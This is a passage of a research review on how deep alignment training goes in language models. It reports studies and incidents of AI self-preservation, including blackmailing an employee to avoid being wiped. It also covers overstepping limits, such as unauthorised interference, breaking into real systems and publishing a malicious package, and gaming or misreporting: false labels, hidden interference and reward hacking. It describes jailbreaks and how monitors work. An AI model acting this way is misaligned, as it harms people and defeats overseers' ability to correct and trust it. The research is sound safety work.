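Developers usually add safeguards around a chatbot's model. Separate classifiers look for signs of misuse in requests, answers, the model's written reasoning or its activations, and can block an answer before the user sees it. Developers also ban accounts and fix jailbreaks that testers report. The institute credits recent progress to a combination of safety training, monitoring and faster fixes. Timm and colleagues think the most robust systems owe their strength to more than a year of work on such layered defences.

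Jailbreak tests of complete products, run through the developers' interfaces, are hard to interpret as evidence about the models. When an attack fails, the model may have declined the request or a filter may have stopped the answer.

The difference between biology and other areas suggests that much of the models' resistance to jailbreaks comes from filters and other targeted defences. If a model had learned a general aversion to causing harm, we wouldn't expect jailbreaking it to take five hours on one subject and ten minutes on others. According to the institute, some monitoring systems cover only one category of misuse, which would produce this pattern. Training aimed only at biology could produce it too. The institute adds that some categories are easier to defend because they have fewer legitimate uses, so developers can block more requests without getting in the way of ordinary users.

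OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) helps to distinguish the role of a model's training from that of the safeguards around it. The company says it made GPT-5.6 more robust largely by improving the system around the model, including classifiers that read its activations. For Astra, it built on this by training the model further. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

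FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol, yet the model refused only 59 percent of the requests in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI used different attacks, which were probably much harder to resist because the company designs such tests to break its earlier models. Still, the results suggest that a product can be considerably more robust than the model inside it.

Suppose the model gives in to a share m of attacks, and the outer safeguards miss a share s of the harmful answers that result. The product then fails on a share

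m × s

of attacks. The table uses OpenAI's refusal rates for the models and invented figures for the safeguards:

| Model | Attacks that get past the model | Harmful answers the safeguards miss | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less robust model, stronger safeguards | 41% | 1% | 0.41% |
| More robust model, weaker safeguards | 8.5% | 5% | 0.43% |

A tester who saw only the finished products would find them about equally safe, although attacks on one of the underlying models succeed nearly five times as often. The outer safeguards are also less useful if they miss the same attacks that succeed against the model. OpenAI trains its model and classifiers separately to reduce this overlap. Wei and colleagues warn that a monitor weaker than the model may be unable to interpret a disguised request that the model can follow, so monitors have to improve as models do.

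The improvement in Astra itself is more relevant to the superficial alignment hypothesis. OpenAI tested the model without its production safeguards, and half of the prompts in the fixed tests came from an attacker program that OpenAI hadn't used in training. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that adapted over several messages and were quite different from those in its training. This is decent evidence that the training taught Astra to do more than recognise a list of known attacks, though some attacks still succeeded.

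A model can also resist jailbreaks and still misjudge which requests to refuse. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested the safeguarded version of Astra on requests that it thought a model should refuse. Astra refused 82.9 percent of them, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it answered 95.3 percent of harmless requests, down from 99 percent. Although Astra had withstood four teams of professional attackers, it still answered about one in six of the requests SecureBio wanted it to refuse.

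Outer safeguards apply only when people use the model through its developer's system. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch off the monitoring, which leaves only what the model has learned. Misuse filters also mainly detect dangerous user requests, so they may not help when a model chooses a harmful action nobody asked for.

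## Does good behaviour carry over to situations unlike the training?

A model can also fail without an attacker. Developers train it on a limited set of situations and then release it into others, some of them out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training. Agents often meet such situations because they use tools to read email, run code or send messages, sometimes for hours without supervision. Models that behaved well in conversation have behaved badly as agents. Anthropic's attempts to fix this are some of the best evidence on how to make good behaviour carry over. In those experiments, the content of the training examples mattered much more than their number.

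### Blackmail in a fictional office

In 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested models for agentic misalignment, in which a model working with tools chooses a harmful act to protect itself or its goal. In one of the scenarios, all of which were fictional, a model has the goal of serving American interests and can read a company's email. It learns that the company is about to wipe it and that Kyle, the employee in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. The model can accept the decision, object openly or threaten to expose the affair.

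Models from many companies sometimes made the blackmail threat. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a short account of the company's response, gives a rate of up to 96 percent for Claude Opus 4. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) recall in a follow-up study, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, that other scenarios involved corporate espionage and murder. Models could make the threat despite recognising the ethical problem. One wrote that using the affair might count as blackmail, then decided that its goal came first.

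### What chat training left out

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the full report on Anthropic's response, considers three explanations. Anthropic's safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, other training might have produced it as a side effect, or safety training might have left a gap. Kutasov and colleagues think the gap was mostly responsible. Nearly all of the Claude 4 models' safety training was RLHF on ordinary chat, without tools. When the models were given tools and a dramatic plot, they fell back on acting the way their pretraining suggested an AI would. Much of the pretraining text about AIs in that position was probably science fiction, in which the AI often turns on people.

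In a test that offered a chance to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, though it still misbehaved quite often under its own name. The model seems to have learned how Claude should behave more thoroughly than how an AI should behave. Anthropic also ran a scaled-down version of its safety training on a smaller model. Misconduct fell only slightly and levelled off early, so more of the same training would probably not have helped much.

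The researchers then trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs. Misconduct fell significantly, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The training could have worked even if the diagnosis was wrong, so this is limited evidence for the diagnosis. But misconduct also fell during reinforcement learning, which counts against the idea that it was learned from the rewards.

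Wei and colleagues had attributed some jailbreaks to a similar gap. An attacker has to look for situations that safety training missed, but an agent can encounter one during ordinary work.

### Correct conduct and good reasons

Kutasov and colleagues measured misconduct with honeypots, which are tests that give a model a tempting chance to misbehave. They averaged the results of three honeypots, which involved blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

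The researchers had Claude write tens of thousands of dilemmas much like the honeypots and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved correctly. Supervised fine-tuning on these transcripts reduced Sonnet 4's misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent, even though every example showed the right choice in a nearly identical situation. Selecting answers with the reward model from Anthropic's RLHF worked even worse. The researchers think the reward model, like Claude, was poor at recognizing good conduct in this setting.

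Next, the researchers improved the answers by giving the model extra instructions while it wrote them, for example to be open about its uncertainty, follow established rules and leave final decisions to humans. They removed these instructions before training. The new answers contained more reasoning about ethics, and training on them reduced misconduct to about 3 percent.

The first set of answers also contained some ethical reasoning. In one, the model said that sabotage would compromise its integrity. The experiment therefore compares answers with a little ethical reasoning to answers with a lot of it. The reasoning was part of the visible answer because the researchers had switched off the model's separate thinking.

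In the third kind of data, a user asked the AI for advice about a dilemma that the AI did not face itself, such as whether to get around a rule to achieve a reasonable goal. The AI gave a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written statement of how its models should behave and why.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Average misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 22% |
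| Test-like dilemmas, correct conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the larger set of test-like dilemmas, using about one twenty-eighth of the data. It also did better on a broad automated audit of the model's behaviour, where training on the dilemmas had brought no improvement.

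We can't tell how much of this 28-fold advantage came from the advice format and how much from rewriting the answers. To produce the advice data, Claude drafted each answer with part of the constitution in its instructions, then reviewed the whole exchange and rewrote the answer to fit the constitution better. When the advice data was made without the rewriting step, misconduct was 19 percent, hardly better than with no training. Training on test-like dilemmas had reached 3 percent without that step. Kutasov and colleagues don't report what happens when the answers to test-like dilemmas are rewritten too.

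Rewriting can change an answer's length, tone and accuracy as well as its reasons. The results are strong evidence that better answers help, but somewhat weaker evidence that they help because they explain why an action is right.

### Little data is not the same as shallow content

A smaller dataset can change a model more deeply than a larger one. The 10,000 examples of correct conduct contained 40 times as many tokens as LIMA's training set, but they taught the model surprisingly little, even about dilemmas very similar to those it had trained on. The advice contained only four times as many tokens as LIMA's set, yet it changed how the model used tools in situations absent from the data.

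Zhou and colleagues argued that if alignment is superficial, a small dataset should be enough to teach it. The converse doesn't follow, though people often conclude from a small dataset's success that it taught only a style. Learning the tone of good advice wouldn't explain why a model stopped blackmailing people. The model must have learned something about which actions are acceptable, or learned to apply what it already knew.

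Whether a character blackmails people is more than a matter of format, even if the training only selected a different character from those learned in pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues' own explanation is close to this selection account, which could also be applied to emergent misalignment.

Making the small dataset also required judgement. Somebody had to write the constitution, and Claude, which had itself been trained with RLHF, drafted and revised every answer.

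### The constitution as reading matter

If the advice worked because it taught principles, teaching the constitution directly might work too. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write articles, podcast transcripts and other documents about the constitution, along with stories about AIs that followed it. They trained a base model on these as in pretraining, then gave it a short round of ordinary chat training. With a large set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. The starting rate is higher than in the earlier experiments because it counts only blackmail, and because the model had much less safety training.

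Quantity did matter here, since the blackmail rate kept falling as the set of documents grew to about 350 million tokens, more than 400 times the size of LIMA's dataset. The model learned less about what the constitution says when the same information was in chat form, though the gap between the two forms was smaller on open-ended questions about values.

Models that knew the constitution better also blackmailed less, so they had not just memorised the text. But their answers about what Claude believes differed from their answers about what they themselves believe. This was true even of Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests it hadn't fully taken on the character it could describe.

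The gains lasted through reinforcement learning. The researchers prepared four versions of a smaller model, three of them trained on the documents, and then trained all four on tasks that rewarded harmlessness. The versions that were better aligned at the start remained so. This is encouraging, but the rewards favoured the same behaviour as the documents, so the test doesn't show whether the gains would survive rewards for conflicting behaviour.

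In another experiment, the researchers kept the users' harmful requests unchanged but added more varied background instructions and descriptions of tools that the model never needed. Misconduct on the honeypots still fell faster during training than with chat alone. The report's introduction calls the effect substantial, while its results section calls it small but significant. Even a small effect supports the diagnosis, because it suggests that simply having tools present had made the situation unfamiliar.

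### What a perfect score leaves open

According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are also the only released models that the company trained on dilemmas similar to the test, so their scores are weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models in situations far from its training. These models differ in other ways too, but the experiments on Sonnet 4 also suggest that training on scenarios close to the test mostly made the test a poor measure of behaviour elsewhere.

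Publication may also have spoiled the blackmail scenario as a test. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pretraining ended before the scenario became public, but later models may have been trained on text about it. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes a small rerun of two of the 2025 scenarios with newer models from three companies. It concludes that current training makes models refuse these well-known scenarios, and that a real test would need harder and less public ones.

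Lynch and colleagues built scenarios unlike the training. In one, an agent in an AI laboratory objects to an experiment, and the project leader overrules the objection. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Most of the other models also interfered sometimes, but nearly always told the team. The researchers had searched for failures and adjusted the scenario to particular models, so the rates can't be used to rank models. A model with no failures in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of 16 percent.

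Claude models in particular did badly on another of their tests. A model had to read a transcript in which a second model refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and label whether the second model had complied. The right label was plainly "non-compliant". When the prompt said that this label would be used to train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6 percent of the time. When the prompt said that the "compliant" label would be used that way instead, it gave the wrong label 16.7 percent of the time. A stricter definition of compliance reduced the first figure to 6.7 percent, mostly because the model then declined to give a label.

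These models seem to have applied their values to a new situation, which is what Anthropic's training aims for, but they did so by giving false answers. Nobody has shown that training on the constitution caused this. Lynch and colleagues also chose transcripts on subjects that Claude models tend to care about, such as mass surveillance. Still, values that carry over to new situations can lead to behaviour the developer doesn't want.

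Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a few scenarios on small and medium-sized models and don't fully understand why the methods work. They warn that results may differ at other companies, and that the methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. The study was also a developer's test of its own models. Outsiders can try similar methods on open models, but they can't repeat the experiments on Claude because they don't have its weights.

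### Do reasons help in other models?

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tried a similar approach on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They wrote a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game a test, favour America, and prefer certain cheeses. The last two made it easy to check whether the model had learned the constitution at all. One version of the constitution gave no reasons for the rules, a second said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and a third derived the other rules from American interests. They trained models on documents about each version, then on example answers, then with reinforcement learning.

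The models learned the rules, but the reasons made little difference. On the agentic misalignment test, the model with reasons based on American interests did about as badly as the original model, and the other two did somewhat worse.

Khursheed and colleagues then used rewards that pushed against the constitution, which Kutasov and colleagues had not tried. They rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 training steps, the share of these requests that the original model answered harmfully had risen from 8 to 82 percent. The models trained on a constitution had reached 60 percent by then, and they caught up with the original model by step 120. Models trained without the rule against harm were no less resistant, so learning that rule had little to do with the delay.

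The constitution did affect how the models explained themselves, mostly by giving them rules to argue around. They argued that their rules didn't apply, for instance because a weapon was only small, before giving 92 percent of their harmful answers. The original model did this before 34 percent of its harmful answers.

This is good evidence that teaching a constitution doesn't protect a model from later rewards for breaking it. It is weaker evidence about the effect of teaching reasons, because "avoid harm, since harm would damage America's lead in AI" is a weak ethical argument. The model was also fairly small. A fair test of Anthropic's explanation would compare training that gives good reasons with training that gives none, while keeping the quality of the answers the same.

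A model may also give the right answer about what someone should do, but act differently in that person's place. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) asked models which option somebody else should choose in a dilemma, then put the same models in that person's place. In one scenario, a hospital will get a bonus that pays for three jobs if its average emergency wait is below 30 minutes, but the true figure is 38. OLMo-3-7B answered that an employee called Dana should enter 38, but when it played Dana, it entered 29 in 20 of 32 runs. It acted against its own answer in about one in five of the scenarios that passed the study's checks, more often than in matching scenarios without the pressure.

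Two assistants built on the same Llama 3.1 base model differed on this test. Meta's acted against its own judgement, while Tulu 3, from the research institute Ai2, showed no measurable gap between its judgement and its actions. So pretraining doesn't determine whether a model acts on the values it can state. The models could reason before judging but had to act at once. Letting them think about the stakes before acting reduced the gap, but it mainly moved them towards following the stated rule, even when that would hurt somebody.

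It is also hard to predict how training a model on one value will affect others. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, cite earlier work in which training for empathy made models more likely to promote conspiracy theories. They trained models on single values from Anthropic's constitution and measured the effect on 66 values. How similar two values sounded in writing had almost no relation to how training on one affected the other (a correlation of 0.05), so a developer can't learn much about such side effects by reading the constitution. The similarity of the model's activations when it applied the two values was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45.

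### When training rewards cheating

Gaps in safety training matter more if other training teaches bad habits, such as reward hacking, which means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded instead of doing the task. In a 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, a model that learned to cheat on the company's own programming tasks later misbehaved in tests unrelated to programming, for example by sabotaging work and cooperating with malicious people. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, making RLHF safety training more diverse, and "inoculation prompting", which presents the cheating as acceptable during training. The success of more diverse safety training fits Kutasov and colleagues' diagnosis.

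The wider misbehaviour may depend on details of the training. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the study with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. Their models often learned to cheat, but the effect on other behaviour was inconsistent. The most striking case was a 7-billion-weight Olmo model, which gave misaligned answers to 2.5 percent of a set of general questions but misbehaved 65 percent of the time in a scenario where it could frame a colleague. In a second run of the same training, the figures were 3.5 and 39 percent, so a tester who only asked questions would have found little wrong in either run.

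### Real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had to find a hidden piece of information in a practice target. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic had switched off its usual cyber safeguards, as is normal in such tests, so the models' behaviour depended mostly on their own judgement.

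In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key from one of them to get into a security company's database. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation. But when Anthropic replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the history of the run, were much more likely to recognise that the systems were real. Anthropic concludes that the model was reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

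Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because the company's name was nearly the same as the fictional target's. In replays, the model acted against the company's site 69 percent of the time. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced this to 23 percent, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. The model hardly ever asked on its own whether there were any limits.

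Such incidents are rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe, but most of those transcripts showed no sign that the model had internet access, without which it could not fail in this way. They can also happen without a configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions there.

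Anthropic has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* in its released models since Opus 4.5, so Opus 4.7 was presumably trained with them. The methods may well have made the incidents less likely, but they didn't prevent them. The audits before release didn't lead Anthropic to expect misbehaviour this serious either. Neither the training nor the tests had included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of reality and simulation and had no permitted solution.

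Anthropic has since built a simulated version. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for the newer Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. Rates in ordinary use are probably much lower, because an AI auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models also did harm only after stating, correctly in this case, that the situation was simulated.

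Anthropic couldn't identify a single cause, but it found a decision it regrets. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The training for one included tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately, and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The training for the other left these tasks out, partly because Anthropic suspected that they made the model lazy. Anthropic released the second version because employees found it more useful and its slightly worse alignment scores were within the normal variation between training runs. In a later experiment, the company trained a copy of the half-finished model on a wider range of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, the copy averaged 2.8 and the released model 4.1.

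## Can alignment be taught before fine-tuning begins?

According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, fine-tuning mostly selects among behaviours that a model learned in pretraining. If that is right, changing what the model learns in pretraining should change how it behaves after fine-tuning. Developers could therefore teach good behaviour earlier, as Anthropic did when it trained models on documents about Claude's constitution.

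Several studies in 2026 tested this by training models on different text and then fine-tuning them identically. The earlier text changed how the models behaved after fine-tuning, sometimes a great deal. But the change may not be reliable, because a little conflicting training often overrode it.

### Text about well-behaved AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked whether the web's many stories and articles about dangerous AI make models misbehave. They compared four models with 6.9 billion weights, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. The first model saw ordinary web text. The second saw web text from which a keyword filter had removed most documents about AI, about 9 percent of the total. The third and fourth saw ordinary text mixed with machine-written documents about AIs facing high-stakes choices, which made up about 1 percent of the data. The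 AIs in these documents behaved badly in the third model's data and well in the fourth's.

Claude wrote the test's 4,174 questions from articles and textbook chapters on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, and the bad one usually helps the AI gain power or avoid shutdown. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the new model loyal either to the developers' goals or to the old model's. The machine-written documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers used the other 1,503, which had no matching documents, to test whether the effect carries over to other situations. Small models tend to favour whichever option comes first, so the researchers averaged the results over both orders, as well as over four wordings.

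All four models then went through the same post-training, with about two million example conversations followed by direct preference optimization. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. For the last column, the prompt also included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Pretraining text | Base model, matched questions | Base model, held-out questions | After post-training, matched questions |
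|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and most of the benefit remained after post-training. Without the instruction to be harmless, the gap after post-training was slightly smaller, at 35 percent versus 13 percent.

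Random guessing would score 50 percent on this test, so the model trained on ordinary text showed almost no preference. But when Tice and colleagues added the documents about badly behaved AIs only near the end of pretraining, the base models chose the bad action 67 to 74 percent of the time, which is good evidence that the text causes the behaviour.

The third row is harder to explain, because the model that saw bad examples throughout pretraining ended up better aligned after post-training than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that is familiar with it. If so, the idea that models imitate whatever they read about AI is incomplete.

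The test may also be too easy. The training data included thousands of documents about situations similar to each matched question, and even the held-out questions had the same two-option form. Fiction about friendly AIs, including classics such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten with an AI companion, had far less effect than documents aimed at the test situations. Two ordinary open models of similar size, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, chose the bad action only 8 and 13 percent of the time after post-training. The comparison is imperfect because they were considerably better at mathematics than Tice and colleagues' models, but a low score evidently doesn't require special pretraining.

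OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tests the same documents on a more capable model, about the size of the company's reasoning model o4-mini. During midtraining, a stage between the bulk of pretraining and fine-tuning, OpenAI trained one copy of the model on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. It then trained all three on reasoning problems, with no safety training.

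The copies ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' questions, though they were closer together. Both sets of documents usually helped about equally on more varied tests in conversation, and the average differences weren't significant on tests in which the models worked as agents. OpenAI suggests that the documents may work mainly by making alignment a more prominent topic for the model, however the AIs in them behave. However, good examples helped more on the blackmail test. The experiment included no safety training, so it also can't show how well the documents would have worked alongside it. Still, it gives a strong reason not to treat the fall from 45 to 9 percent as a forecast for deployed agents.

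### The same cheese, different lessons

A model could usually draw more than one lesson from example answers. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) give the example of an assistant that prefers cream cheese to Brie. It might value affordable things, value American things, or just like cream cheese, and more conversations about cheese won't settle which.

The researchers trained two copies of the base model Llama-3.1-8B, each on machine-written documents about a different model spec. One spec attributed the cheese preferences to valuing affordability, and the other to pro-American values. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese. The first copy came to prefer cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

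This seems to show that a model can learn different things from identical fine-tuning, depending on which explanation it saw first. However, the documents might have taught the values by themselves, with the cheese adding nothing. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, checked this by calculating

(T₁₁ − T₁₀) − (T₀₁ − T₀₀),

where T is the strength of the value. The first subscript is 1 if the model saw the documents, and the second is 1 if it had the cheese fine-tuning. The result is positive if the fine-tuning strengthens the value more in a model that has already seen the explanation.

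Baines and colleagues tested six models with both values, pro-American values and affordability. Of the 12 results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five showed no significant effect. In their Llama model, the effect appeared for pro-American values but not for affordability. They ran each version only once and couldn't copy every detail of the original experiment, but the cheese effect seems to occur in some models and not others.

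The safety results have held up better. Li, Wichers and colleagues wrote a spec about self-preservation. It explains, for instance, why fear of being shut down can distort a model's judgement, and it borrows from Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained two Qwen models on 41 million tokens of documents about this spec, then fine-tuned them on short conversations in which an assistant followed it. They tested the models for agentic misalignment in scenarios like those of Lynch and colleagues, which were nothing like the fine-tuning conversations. The table gives the average rate of misconduct:

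| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor fine-tuning on the spec | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning with written reasoning | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning alone came close to these results. Baines and colleagues tested the released models and got similar figures. When they trained a version of Qwen2.5 themselves, its misconduct rate was 6 percent with the documents and 44 percent without them.

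Models that had seen the documents also needed 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data for the same result. These ratios don't count the 41 million tokens of documents, so they measure the reduction in example conversations, not in total training text. That reduction may still be valuable if good examples are hard to write. But when fine-tuning included written reasoning and used up to 80,000 examples, both versions of Qwen3 came close to zero misconduct, and the test could no longer detect a difference between them. Heavy fine-tuning may therefore be able to achieve the same result without the documents.

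Li, Wichers and colleagues also compared three specs built on the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another added the reasons for them, and the third instead added detailed subrules about as long as the reasons. Reasons and subrules both reduced misconduct, but reasons were better at stopping the model from twisting a rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5 did this 20 percent of the time with bare rules, 12 percent with subrules and 2 percent with reasons. Khursheed and colleagues found almost no benefit from reasons, perhaps because their reasons were weaker.

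The main attraction of such training is that it might cover situations nobody can demonstrate in advance. Baines and colleagues tested this with an invented charter of seven clauses for assigning ships' crews to trading runs. Their documents covered all seven clauses, but the fine-tuning examples used only five. When trained on the documents, GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion weights, followed the other two clauses 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent without them. In a model with 27 billion weights, the figure rose only from 26 to 37 percent. The gains were smaller still when the documents described these two clauses without showing an AI applying them.

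### Safety judgements inside the text

Another approach keeps the ordinary pretraining text and adds comments to it. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li and colleagues built an artificial world of drugs and their effects, and also tried this approach on real web text. They split the text into segments of roughly 100 words, had a small classifier judge each one, and inserted its verdict after the segment. The verdict was either "safe" or "unsafe" with the type of danger, and an unsafe verdict came with a marker that ends the text. They also added verdicts to the fine-tuning examples, so the finished model judges its own answer as it writes and can stop partway through.

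Shallow safety alignment leaves out this ability. Li and colleagues tested whether teaching it in pretraining helps by comparing their model, with 1.7 billion weights, to one trained on the verdicts only in fine-tuning. Their model recognised 91 percent of unsafe answers, compared with 80 percent for the other, but raised slightly more false alarms. It also resisted attacks better, as did versions with 135 million to 4 billion weights. But among models trained on the verdicts only in fine-tuning, larger ones were better at recognising danger, so including the verdicts in pretraining may matter less for this skill in a much larger model.

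Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found the opposite trend for values. They added short first-person comments, based on a constitution, to about 10 percent of their pretraining documents. Some models saw the comments throughout pretraining and others only at the end. On moral dilemmas that the training hadn't targeted, starting early lowered the rate of risky choices by about 4 percentage points in a small model and 19 points in a larger one. Adding the comments only at the end worked as well or better for resisting jailbreaks.

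Tice and colleagues, by contrast, found little advantage in starting early. After post-training, the misconduct rate was 15 percent when they added good examples only in the last 1 percent of base-model training, and 13 percent when the examples ran throughout. The two studies may differ because Tice and colleagues' documents closely matched the test, while Minder and colleagues' dilemmas required a broader change. Minder and colleagues tested only two model sizes, the larger with 3 billion weights. They also measured which listed option a model gave the higher probability, because the models often hedged or refused when they wrote freely. Neither study shows what a model like Claude or GPT-6 would do with real tools.

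Timing largely determines the cost. Tice and colleagues estimate that training one of their models from scratch costs about $35,000, which is cheap only because the models are tiny by current standards. A developer can't restart pretraining of a frontier model every time it revises its spec, but it can repeat a short stage at the end. The text itself adds less to the cost, since the comments in Minder and colleagues' study made up about half a percent of the training tokens. Adding good examples may also reduce a model's ability. In Tice and colleagues' tests, models with the examples scored 2 to 4 points lower on average across seven benchmarks, but there was only one run of each model, so part of the drop could be chance.

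### Does it survive further training?

Tice and colleagues trained their finished models on another 728 million tokens of harmless quiz questions and Python programming, and misconduct stayed at about the same level. This counts against the strong pull back towards pretraining that Ji and colleagues' theory of elasticity predicts. When Minder and colleagues trained their models on chemistry texts, values weakened in every model, but remained stronger in those taught before fine-tuning. The models had answered about 2 percent of one set of harmful requests before the chemistry training, and answered 20 to 60 percent after it, with no clear benefit from the earlier teaching. Mixing 3,000 safety examples into the 60,000 chemistry ones restored the models' resistance to such requests.

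When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on poor medical, financial or sports advice, however, all four developed emergent misalignment. The model previously trained on text about well-behaved AIs did no better than the others.

Baines and colleagues studied a subtler threat, in which a few later examples conflict with what the model learned earlier. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about their charter, then on 8,192 decisions in which the crew that the charter favoured was also the cheapest. In later tests where the charter favoured a more expensive crew, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones in which the cheapest crew was chosen over the one the charter favoured. With this change, the model followed the charter 13 percent of the time, although it still described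 and endorsed the charter in conversation about as much as before.

The result is understandable, because the other 8,028 examples fitted both motives and only those 164 indicated which to follow. But real fine-tuning data contains many such accidents, and a developer would not have noticed anything wrong by asking the model about its values.

The protection was stronger in their reproduction of the safety experiment. When 2 percent of the training examples opposed the spec, Qwen2.5's misconduct rose from 6 to 31 percent, compared with 65 percent for a model that hadn't seen the documents. When 20 percent of the examples opposed the spec, misconduct reached 67 percent, as high as before any of this training. Qwen3 returned to its original level only when 80 percent of the examples did.

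Rewards can also weaken what a model learned earlier. Khursheed and colleagues trained models on programming tasks that rewarded cheating. Models that had already learned a constitution with a rule against gaming tests still learned to cheat, and adding a reward for following the constitution during the same training didn't reduce the cheating. In the experiment that rewarded harmful answers, the added reward only slowed the shift toward such answers, and by the end the models still gave them to 65 percent of the disguised requests.

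How well the verdicts in *Beyond Safe Data* prevent harmful answers depends heavily on who runs the later training. Li and colleagues first assumed that customers fine-tune the model through its developer, who can mix in a few of the model's original fine-tuning examples, including the verdicts, and make every answer begin with a verdict. Under these conditions, the model gave harmful answers to none of the test requests after harmless fine-tuning and to 7 percent after harmful fine-tuning. Without those two precautions, which nobody can impose on people who download the weights, the figures were 21 and 80 percent.

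## Does training on human ratings go deeper than copying examples?

Khursheed and colleagues found that rewards can override what a model learned from documents, so rewards are evidently a strong form of training. Defenders of human feedback often think RLHF is also a deeper form of training than SFT. In their view, RLHF teaches a model to be a good assistant, not just to sound like one as SFT does, because RLHF grades what the model does.

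Training on human ratings may go somewhat deeper than copying examples, since reinforcement learning often carries over to new situations better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT), although much of the difference disappears when SFT uses comparable data. But a model can only learn from ratings what the raters notice, and people notice how an answer looks more easily than whether it is right.

### What a score can teach that an example can't

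An example answer doesn't show which of its parts mattered, or what was wrong with the answer the model would otherwise have given. Suppose a model tends to invent references. A thousand well-referenced examples won't include any invented ones, and they may make the habit worse by teaching the model that good answers have references. A rater who catches an invented reference in the model's own answer can mark that answer down.

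RLHF can also train a model on prompts for which nobody has written a good answer, because the reward model scores the answers the model writes itself. But it can't penalise answers the model never writes during training, which is one reason safety training barely changes the model's predictions for the later words of an answer.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared the stages of this training and found that RLHF generalised to unfamiliar inputs better than SFT but made the model's answers less varied. Most later comparisons replace the human raters with a program that checks answers, so they show what reinforcement learning can do, but not what human judgement adds to it.

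### When the rules change

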